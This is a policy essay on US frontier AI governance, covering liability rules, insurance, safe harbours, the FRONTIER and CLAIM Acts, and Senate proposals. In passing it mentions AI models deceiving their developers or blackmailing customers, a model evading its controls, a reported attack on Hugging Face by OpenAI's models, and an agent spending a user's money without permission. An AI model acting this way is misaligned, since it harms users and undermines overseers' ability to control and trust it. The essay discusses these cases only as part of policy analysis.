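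Legislators could also enact the rule themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill in July that would make frontier developers strictly liable. It would let victims bring class actions, prohibit forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give people six years to sue after they discover an injury. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's damages to others, so a large laboratory could not make the startups that license its model pay them. Because the duty would fall only on frontier developers, the bill would create a special regime rather than general law.

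Critics often object that stronger liability would make companies too cautious. Amir and colleagues cite research finding that liability rules often discourage useful products when a technology is new and uncertain. Under strict liability, a developer bears the full cost of an accident but collects only part of the benefit of a product such as a model that helps chemists find drugs.

Strict liability also does little for the judgment-proof problem, and can make it worse. Under negligence, a company that takes due care owes nothing, so a precaution that a court would require removes its whole expected payment. Under strict liability the same precaution only halves the payment:

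| Developer's assets | Precaution saves, under strict liability | Precaution saves, under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $300 million | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| $10 billion | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

The precaution still costs $200,000, so the $300 million company buys it under negligence and skips it under strict liability. The $20 million company skips it under both rules. The advantage of negligence disappears if the court cannot tell what a careful developer would have done, which is likely for something as new as training a frontier model.

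### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's most original proposal deals with harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. Courts could not collect damages after such a disaster, so he would have them collect earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a mild case of this kind, in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. The same safeguard failure might have let it spend far more.

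Say an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $50 million. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a related accident that does $5 million of damage. If courts add $500 million in punitive damages to the smaller accident, the company expects to pay an extra $50 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

This gives poorer companies a stronger incentive to take precautions than ordinary damages do. The disaster is so unlikely that a developer worth $20 million has an expected loss of only $2,000 from it. The smaller accident is a thousand times more likely, and an award that wiped the company out would raise its expected loss on that accident from $500,000 to $2 million. That is still far below $50 million, but it is enough to make some precautions worth paying for.

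American courts would probably resist. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is a hundred times the compensation. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert said 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a million, the right award would be $500 million by the first estimate and $5 million by the second. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely.

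### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which addresses the judgment-proof problem. In the original example, an insurer that covered the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $1 million a year without the precaution and $500,000 with it. The $20 million company would then save $500,000 in premiums by spending $200,000, so it would take the precaution, as the rich company does.

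Liability insurance gives a company reason to be careful only if the insurer can see whether the company took precautions. If the insurer can't tell, it will charge the same either way, and the company, having passed on its risk, has no reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) sets out when insurers do and do not overcome this problem. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

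Insurers have plenty of ways to make customers careful. They can:

- leave the customer to pay part of each loss
- set each customer's premium by its own risk
- inspect the customer, or refuse cover to one that ignores a safety code
- pay for safety research, or lobby government for stricter rules

Insurers have also failed in well-documented ways, underpricing risk to win market share and, in some cases, encouraging customers to comply only superficially or to hide information that could help a plaintiff.

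Trout argues that insurance can do the most good for catastrophes that hit third parties, because other pressures to be careful are weak there. A company whose product injures its own customers loses sales, which gives it some reason to be careful, but bystanders can't take their business elsewhere. Insurance is especially useful when the company is judgment-proof, expects a government bailout or has overconfident founders. Trout finds several of these problems in frontier AI, which he describes as a young industry with many venture-backed startups racing for market share.

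Whether insurers achieve any of this depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Trout prefers a narrow mandate to a broad one that any cheap policy could satisfy. His would push a few major developers to insure catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, through a single specialised insurer. With no rivals, that insurer couldn't gain market share by underpricing. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures, so that each of them would lose money if another were careless. He would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they leave the risk with that company. He also thinks the scheme works best with no-fault liability, or with a rule that makes one party solely responsible for a given harm. He doesn't expect any of this to happen without government intervention.

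Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Trout responds with case studies of how insurers have priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom he cites, argue that cybersecurity shows the limits of liability and insurance.

Small developers face a more awkward problem. Engine's figure for the average early-stage startup is about $660,000 a year, less than the $700,000 combined cost of the premium and precaution in the example. Supporters can say that a company that cannot afford to insure a risk should not impose it on strangers, and that hardly any startup of that size poses such a risk. But if the law forbids a company to train a model without cover, an insurer that declines to sell it is in effect refusing a licence. Under Trout's mutual, a new company would have to seek cover from a body that its largest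 competitors own.

Amir and colleagues propose a milder scheme for legal-advice tools. The insurer would track a tool's error rate and raise the premium if it rises, while injured users would receive fixed payments without having to go to court. Insurance is much easier to price here because a tool with thousands of users soon produces a record of errors. Trout sees less need for insurance when a product harms its own customers, but people who use these tools because they don't know the law may be unable to tell good advice from bad, in which case the market won't discipline developers.

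### Safe harbours

Legislators could also offer a safe harbour to companies that follow a published standard. A startup without a lawyer can read the standard and get a rough idea of its legal position, which is rarely possible under negligence law.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect an AI developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, makes an error while using its product for a client, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. The protection would override state law, except for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that developers would qualify only if they published key design specifications and a model card, which summarizes what a model does and how well.

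The disclosure should help a doctor decide whether to trust the tool. It would not make a badly designed tool safer, and an injured patient could sue only the doctor over the error. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislators to be careful about letting compliance shield a developer from lawsuits. A fixed standard also gives up much of liability's appeal, because a company that has met the standard has less reason to look for better precautions. And the shield is worth little to the companies that liability deters least. In the example, complete immunity would save the $20 million developer $20,000 a year, so it would not spend $200,000 to qualify.

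### The October 2026 draft

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had co-written June's pre-emption draft, released her own liability proposal. Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026) gives the proposal's full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. It is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

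Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties harmed by AI agents to sue the developer. The Next Web reports its most important term, strict liability, which would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A hospital whose records an agent had destroyed would not have to prove what the developer should have done differently. By the arithmetic above, strict liability would most change the behaviour of developers rich enough to pay damages.

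Other proposals stay closer to negligence. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The earlier AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when one causes harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. A company that only deployed the system could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent.

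That last term helps victims of a bankrupt developer, because they can still sue the deployer. It could also hurt small developers, because a bank choosing between two models would have a legal reason to buy from the company less likely to go bankrupt.

Stronger liability law has a better chance in the next Congress. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing bills on both company liability and independent testing of advanced systems, so few of them seem to regard lawsuits as a substitute for regulation.

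### Whether an AI rule penalises AI

Lyons's objection to AI-specific liability applies with some force to Trahan's draft. If two companies cause the same injury and only the one that used AI has to pay regardless of fault, the law favours the older method even when it is more dangerous. For example, human drivers might cause 100 accidents and be at fault in 60, while driverless cars cause 70 over the same distance. If drivers pay only when they are at fault and the carmaker always pays, the drivers pay for 60 accidents and the carmaker pays for 70, even though its cars are safer. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues more broadly that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

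Treating AI and human labour equally sometimes supports stricter liability for AI agents. An employer generally has to pay for the harm an employee negligently does at work, even if the employer was careful in hiring and supervising. If the employer replaces that employee with an AI agent, it is unclear who has to pay when the agent causes the same harm. A stricter rule for agents would then remove an advantage that AI now has over human labour. The rule could apply to the business that uses the agent rather than the developer, since that business is in the employer's position and may know much more about the job than the company that trained the model.

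Explosives are a better precedent for developer liability, because the law makes their users strictly liable based on how much damage explosives can do despite all reasonable care. This reasoning supports strict liability for a model that can break into hospital networks, but not for software that ranks job applicants. A legislature following this precedent would have to specify which models are dangerous enough to warrant strict liability, so a liability bill would still need a coverage threshold.

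## The case for special rules for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that require a few large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The laws' coverage thresholds leave nearly every startup under general law, and none of the laws changes who pays for an injury.

People who favour special rules for the largest developers agree with defenders of existing law that a firm of ten people cannot cope with a complicated statute, and that regulators know too little to write detailed technical rules. But they argue that because government knows so little, the handful of companies at the frontier should have to tell it more.

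### Why regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the most developed version of this case in July 2025. They contrast drugs with banking. A drug takes years to develop, and a pill already in the pharmacy rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail elsewhere. American law therefore approves drugs one at a time but supervises many financial companies as whole institutions, with duties that depend partly on their size.

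They think a frontier developer is more like the bank. Some of its dangers have nothing to do with any particular model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method that the company guarded badly. Other dangers come from combining models. A highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with such knowledge might each pass a safety test alone, but the two together could be dangerous. A developer might also use a faulty model to train its successors or to watch for intruders, and the fault would spread through the company.

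Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument for a spending threshold is that government doesn't know enough about which models have dangerous properties. Researchers disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive its developer, and about how worrying the experiments so far are. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous properties would also give developers a reason not to look for them, whereas a company cannot avoid a spending threshold by declining to run a test. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems.

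Unlike bank examiners, an AI regulator would start without decades of failures to learn from and would not yet know what to look for. This is why Ball and Ramakrishnan put gathering information first. They take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so their trigger could be used with any requirement, from a disclosure form to a licence.

### Why rules on use leave gaps

Perault would punish the person who misuses a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some of the most worrying problems arise during training, before the model has any users. If a model has learned to deceive people, an accountancy firm that licenses it has little chance of noticing and may even be the victim. It makes little sense to make customers legally responsible for stopping a model from blackmailing them.

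Legislators would also have to guess which uses will be dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how badly this can go. The bill, which Texas considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on someone's access to services such as banking or opportunities such as a job. Legislators proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

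The bill defined a decision too broadly. A company that advertises a job on social media relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the ad, so it might have needed an impact assessment to post it. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but by their own account the bill exempted companies that the federal government classes as small. Their objection still applies to a larger company, such as a regional supermarket chain, which would have had to answer technical questions about software it did not build.

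But HB 1709, the Texas bill, was unusually sweeping for a use-based bill. Colorado's rule that people must be told when AI influences a decision about them is also based on use, and it requires far less of companies. The Texas bill is evidence against vague definitions more than against regulating uses. The argument about deception is stronger, because even a carefully drafted use-based law would not let the accountancy firm inspect the model's training.

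Use-based rules also matter more to startups, since they can apply to an application builder on its first day of business.

### What the duties add to general law

Under general law a developer can keep its safety practices to itself, provided it does not mislead its customers about them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers, which it defines as frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a frontier AI framework. This document explains how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copied them would have the model. The developer must then follow its framework. If it does not, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation without showing that the lapse misled or hurt anybody.

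New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same plan, with higher penalties of up to $3 million for repeat offenders. It also creates an office to oversee developers and places it in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, so New York has to a small extent adopted Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In California, every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The basic facts are close to a16z's proposed disclosures, but the risk assessments would be much more useful to a government trying to learn about frontier AI.

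Incident reports give officials information that a lawsuit might reveal years later, if at all. California allows developers 15 days to file most reports, and New York allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under California's SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves had copied a frontier model but not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful then.

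Ordinary whistleblower law has a similar gap. It generally protects employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, so it does little for someone worried about a danger that no law yet forbids. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The law gave him little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

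SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on older law. Even a covered employee may struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

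Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, so officials there mostly depend on the company's own account of whether it followed its framework. Illinois added a requirement for an independent audit in July 2026. An auditor could find, for example, that a company promised to test every model for help with biological weapons but skipped the test for two of them, which a regulator could not learn from the published framework alone.

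### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to put these duties into federal law is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. They introduced the bill on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day.

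The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the one before it, and the money thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published framework; annual audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
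| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A pre-revenue laboratory could therefore spend billions of dollars and remain in the first tier.

The bill goes further than California in several places. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believed one had occurred. Stolen weights and any loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was probably the kind of event the bill's drafters had in mind, though the text doesn't define loss of control. Members of the public could also report incidents. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue over violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would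 count as a separate violation. A company at the bottom of the top tier, with revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, could owe $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

Large developers would pay for an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on its findings. Because a developer can comply with a poor framework, very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a licensed body that judges whether the framework is good enough.

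The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that response was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

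This timetable is quick by regulatory standards, but the verifier could not force a developer to fix anything. This part of the bill penalizes a developer that withholds access or fails to respond, but not one that responds with an inadequate plan. Commerce Department regulations might require some corrections. Otherwise, the verifier's negative opinion would have an effect only through publicity or by prompting the government to issue an emergency order.

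Verifiers would have some reason to be lenient, because developers hire them and they would want to keep their customers. They would also have a reason to be strict, because the government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a catastrophe destroyed a city's $2 billion power plant but killed or seriously injured nobody, the city could not sue the verifier that had approved the model that caused it, even if the verifier had lied. The shield should encourage firms to enter a market that hardly exists. The scheme depends on their doing so, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the government licenses the first one able to take the work, and would never begin if no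 firm qualified.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the bill's strongest power, and general law has no quick equivalent. A prosecutor or plaintiff can ask a judge for an injunction but has to find a legal claim that fits.

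The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A developer that applied on the tenth day might get its answer on the fortieth, leaving the Secretary five days to replace the order with a final one. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

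Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Until a final order replaced a provisional one, a developer could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, so a company might have to stop work for six weeks before any judge looked at the evidence. Google could survive that, but a laboratory with one model and a few months' money might not. The emergency power extends even to the lowest tier. Startups that had built on the suspended model would also lose access to it, as they would have under SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The Secretary could limit the damage by restricting only certain uses or customers.

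The same section would also protect developers. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, and a developer could sue to stop an official who bypassed it. The administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models in 2026 without any such statute. Under the bill, an official seeking a similar ban would have to give reasons, notify Congress within three days and let the order lapse unless the Secretary justified it again. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing another ground, such as the security of military supply chains.

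### What states could still do

In exchange, the July bill would have displaced state laws on three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targeted. The June draft would have displaced a broader set of state laws, but only for three years, while the July version had no end date.

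States would have kept their generally applicable laws, including negligence and consumer protection, along with rules for deployers, protections for children and control over their own use of AI, so an injured person could have sued even a developer that had passed every audit. This fits the position well, since the special regime was meant to add to general law. A safe harbour like the one in Senator Lummis's bill would have replaced part of that law.

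The clause on incident reports was broader than it needed to be. As worded, it covered incidents involving any AI model and shielded any developer from state reporting rules specific to AI, while the federal duty to report applied only above 10^26 operations. If a startup's modest medical model had a serious safety failure, a state could not have required a report under an AI-specific law, and the federal duty would not have applied either. A court might have read the clause more narrowly, because its heading mentions only frontier AI.

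Safety groups disliked the bargain. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the pre-emption clause and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected whistleblowers across the whole industry, with rights that employees could not sign away, according to the online essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July bill dropped that protection. The essay points out that employees could still have reported through the public channel, but nothing in the bill would have stopped their employer from firing them for it. California's whistleblower protection might have survived, since whistleblowing is not among the three pre-empted subjects, but employees in states without such protection would have gained none from the bill.

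On November 19, after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, but it keeps the independent verifiers. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three frontier bills now before Congress. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

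The change would make federal law a minimum. OpenAI might have to satisfy California, New York, Illinois and the Commerce Department, each with a different deadline for reporting the same incident. a16z complains about this kind of patchwork, but here it would fall on companies that can afford to comply. A startup below all four thresholds would be exempt from these requirements.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026, with a wider reach but weaker controls. It would count models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, which David Sacks complained about, but its evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act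 lets the Secretary act before a court is involved. Going to court first would better protect companies from a hostile official, which Anthropic has some reason to want, but it would also delay the government in an emergency while it proved its case. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic has since called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

### Companies that write their own rules

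Critics of the state laws object that developers write their own frameworks and so decide how strict to make them. California can penalise a company for breaking its framework, so a company that promises a lot takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises little. A careful lawyer would therefore advise replacing "we will test every model before release" with "we will test models as appropriate", and the frameworks could become vaguer over time.

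Supporters reply that publication exposes vague policies. If three developers name the results that would make them delay a release and a fourth does not, journalists and customers can ask why. That puts some pressure on a company with a reputation to protect, but less on a laboratory that sells nothing to the public.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this better, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. But the test is loose, since a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and the verifier puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Most people would want stronger precautions, especially if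 they would suffer in the disaster without sharing in the benefits. Two honest verifiers' estimates of the probability could also differ by a factor of a hundred.

The revised bill contains many binding duties but, as Hashim and colleagues say, no binding federal safety standards. A company would have to publish, report and submit to assessment, but no rule would state how safe a model must be. Some supporters want more. Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge praised the July bill while calling for "real rules, not voluntary guardrails", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning suggests that if experts cannot yet agree on how to measure deception, a numerical standard written into law today would probably be wrong, and companies would work towards it anyway.

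### Whether disclosure prevents anything

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, with trade secrets and security details redacted. A company could therefore accurately report that a model is dangerous and release the model the same day. Incident reports come later still. Someone who wants to prevent the first catastrophe could reasonably think these reports arrive too late.

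Disclosure can nevertheless make general law work better. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what others in its industry do, and Eastland's reporting found few precedents on how careful AI developers have to be. If most large developers publish that they test agents in a sealed environment before connecting them to the internet, a hospital harmed by an agent that was not tested this way can cite that practice when it sues the developer. A report that mentions a known weakness could also show that the company had been warned. Lawyers know this and will try to keep such admissions out of anything the company publishes. Confidential reports to government, such as the regular summaries of risks from internal use, should therefore be franker, but plaintiffs would not see them.

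Those summaries also address part of the complaint about timing. Developers often use a model themselves for weeks or months before they sell it, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to tell officials about catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. Three months is a long time in this industry, but an official who learns that an unreleased model has begun to evade its controls can still act before customers get it, if the official has the power to do so. In California, the official could pass on a warning or refer a suspected violation to the attorney general. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop the release.

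If the point of the regime is to learn, the law should be able to change when the evidence does. The July bill would require a review at least every two years and let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If the reports showed that some covered developers posed no catastrophic risk, officials could release them from their duties. But officials would have to go back to Congress if the reports showed that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power could help somebody make a weapon.

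## The case for government-set safety standards whatever the developer's size

A company that trained a model with 10^25 operations would have no duties under California's SB 53, even if the model could help somebody design a virus. Some senators and safety groups think a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do. They also want government to write the safety standards and be able to block the release of a model that does not meet them.

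Support for strict government standards and support for covering developers of every size do not always go together. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that found the FRONTIER Act too weak, wants strict federal standards, but its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would apply them only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A bill that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July 2026 has no size limit, but it would not let the government stop a release.

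### Why a developer's size might not matter

Some harms cannot be undone. A bank can refund a customer whom its chatbot misled, but nobody can recall a virus or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, written for the Brookings Institution, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose starting with threats that "cannot be easily corrected", and list cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems.

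A small company could also cause such a harm, as Newsom pointed out when he vetoed SB 1047, and cheaper training will let more small firms build capable models. As the earlier arithmetic showed, liability law gives these firms the least reason to be careful because they can pay for little of the damage. A coverage threshold based on revenue or spending also exempts them from the special regime. The law therefore puts the least pressure on a small company with a dangerous model, which is the best argument for setting safety standards whatever the developer's size.

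The argument for applying standards regardless of size matters less if hardly any small developers pose serious risks. ARI says the most serious risks are concentrated in a handful of rich developers, and the models that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI.

Supporters also distrust standards that companies write for themselves. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since replacing a poor test with a better one also means abandoning a commitment. But a company about to launch a product is badly placed to judge which ones are. This evidence also covers only large companies, and small developers may never have made such promises.

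Supporters also point to the rules for other dangerous products. Sen. Mark Warner likened testing AI before release to safety standards for drugs and cars, according to his office (2026). In ARI's announcement of its plan, its president, Brad Carson, compared AI developers with carmakers, banks and drug companies, all of which follow federal rules.

### Access, blocking and approval

Proposals for government control over model releases differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. If the law only gives officials access to a model, the developer hands it over and releases it on schedule. If officials can block a release, the developer can still go ahead unless they order it not to. If the law requires approval, the developer has to wait until an official grants it.

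The Center for AI Policy has drafted model legislation that would require government approval for frontier AI systems. Independent auditors would certify that a system had enough safeguards, and a new Frontier AI Administration would review their work. The agency could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit.

Beier and MacCarthy also want to require a licence, based on an independent audit, for every frontier model, but the licence would be granted automatically if the government did not act within a set time. They borrow this deadline from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, under which companies planning a large merger notify the government and can usually proceed if it does not object in time. The licence requirement would apply to whoever provides a model to the public, because they think separate rules for developers and deployers invite evasion. Congress would have to word the requirement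 carefully, or a startup whose app runs on OpenAI's model might need a licence too.

### The Senate proposals of autumn 2026

In September John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would have given developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could have blocked the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could have challenged the decision in federal court. The bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

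Courts usually examine a company's care only after someone has been hurt. Under this plan, the commerce secretary could have asked for proof of reasonable precautions beforehand and sent government auditors to test the products, as Ya Libnan reported. The plan would have covered only models with the most advanced capabilities. Reports mentioned no exemption for small developers, so the plan might have covered a small company with such a model. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks stalled later that month.

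On September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for three things:

- government should set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and companies should not
- independent evaluators should examine models and their development, with mandatory audits
- states should remain free to pass stricter laws

The letter doesn't exempt small developers, but it also doesn't define "advanced AI". ARI signed it a month after publishing a plan that exempts developers who spend less than $100 million a year on training. The signatories evidently agree that government should set the standards, but they may disagree about which developers should have to meet them.

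Another bill was already written, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal spent September pressing for a vote on it, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fine for noncompliance at $1 million a day or more. Because the threshold does not depend on sales, the bill would cover a pre-revenue laboratory that trained a large enough model, but not one that trained only small models, however dangerous.

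On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. Cruz objected, but *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner will keep trying. One objection is little evidence of how many senators support the bill. Cruz had earlier dismissed proposals for federal AI standards and certification as "busy-body bureaucracy", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, though he was also negotiating the plan that would have let the government block a model.

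Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a six-point AI safety framework on October 7. She stood to chair the committee again if Democrats won the Senate in November. Under her framework, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) mentions no exemption for small developers. But the framework calls for "proportionate" safeguards, with closer review of systems that show dangerous capabilities, so a small company with a harmless model could face less scrutiny. The framework contains no bill text and leaves penalties to be decided later.

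### How a law without a size threshold would work

Senator Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), shows how to write a law that applies whatever the developer's size. Regardless of computing power, revenue or spending, it covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and any model that somebody could modify to do so.

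The bill would require the provider to give the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Operators of critical infrastructure could use a secure test site, so a power company might learn what a new model could do to its control software before criminals had the model. The bill would require access but not approval, a distinction that King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* also makes by contrasting the bill with the White House's voluntary reviews.

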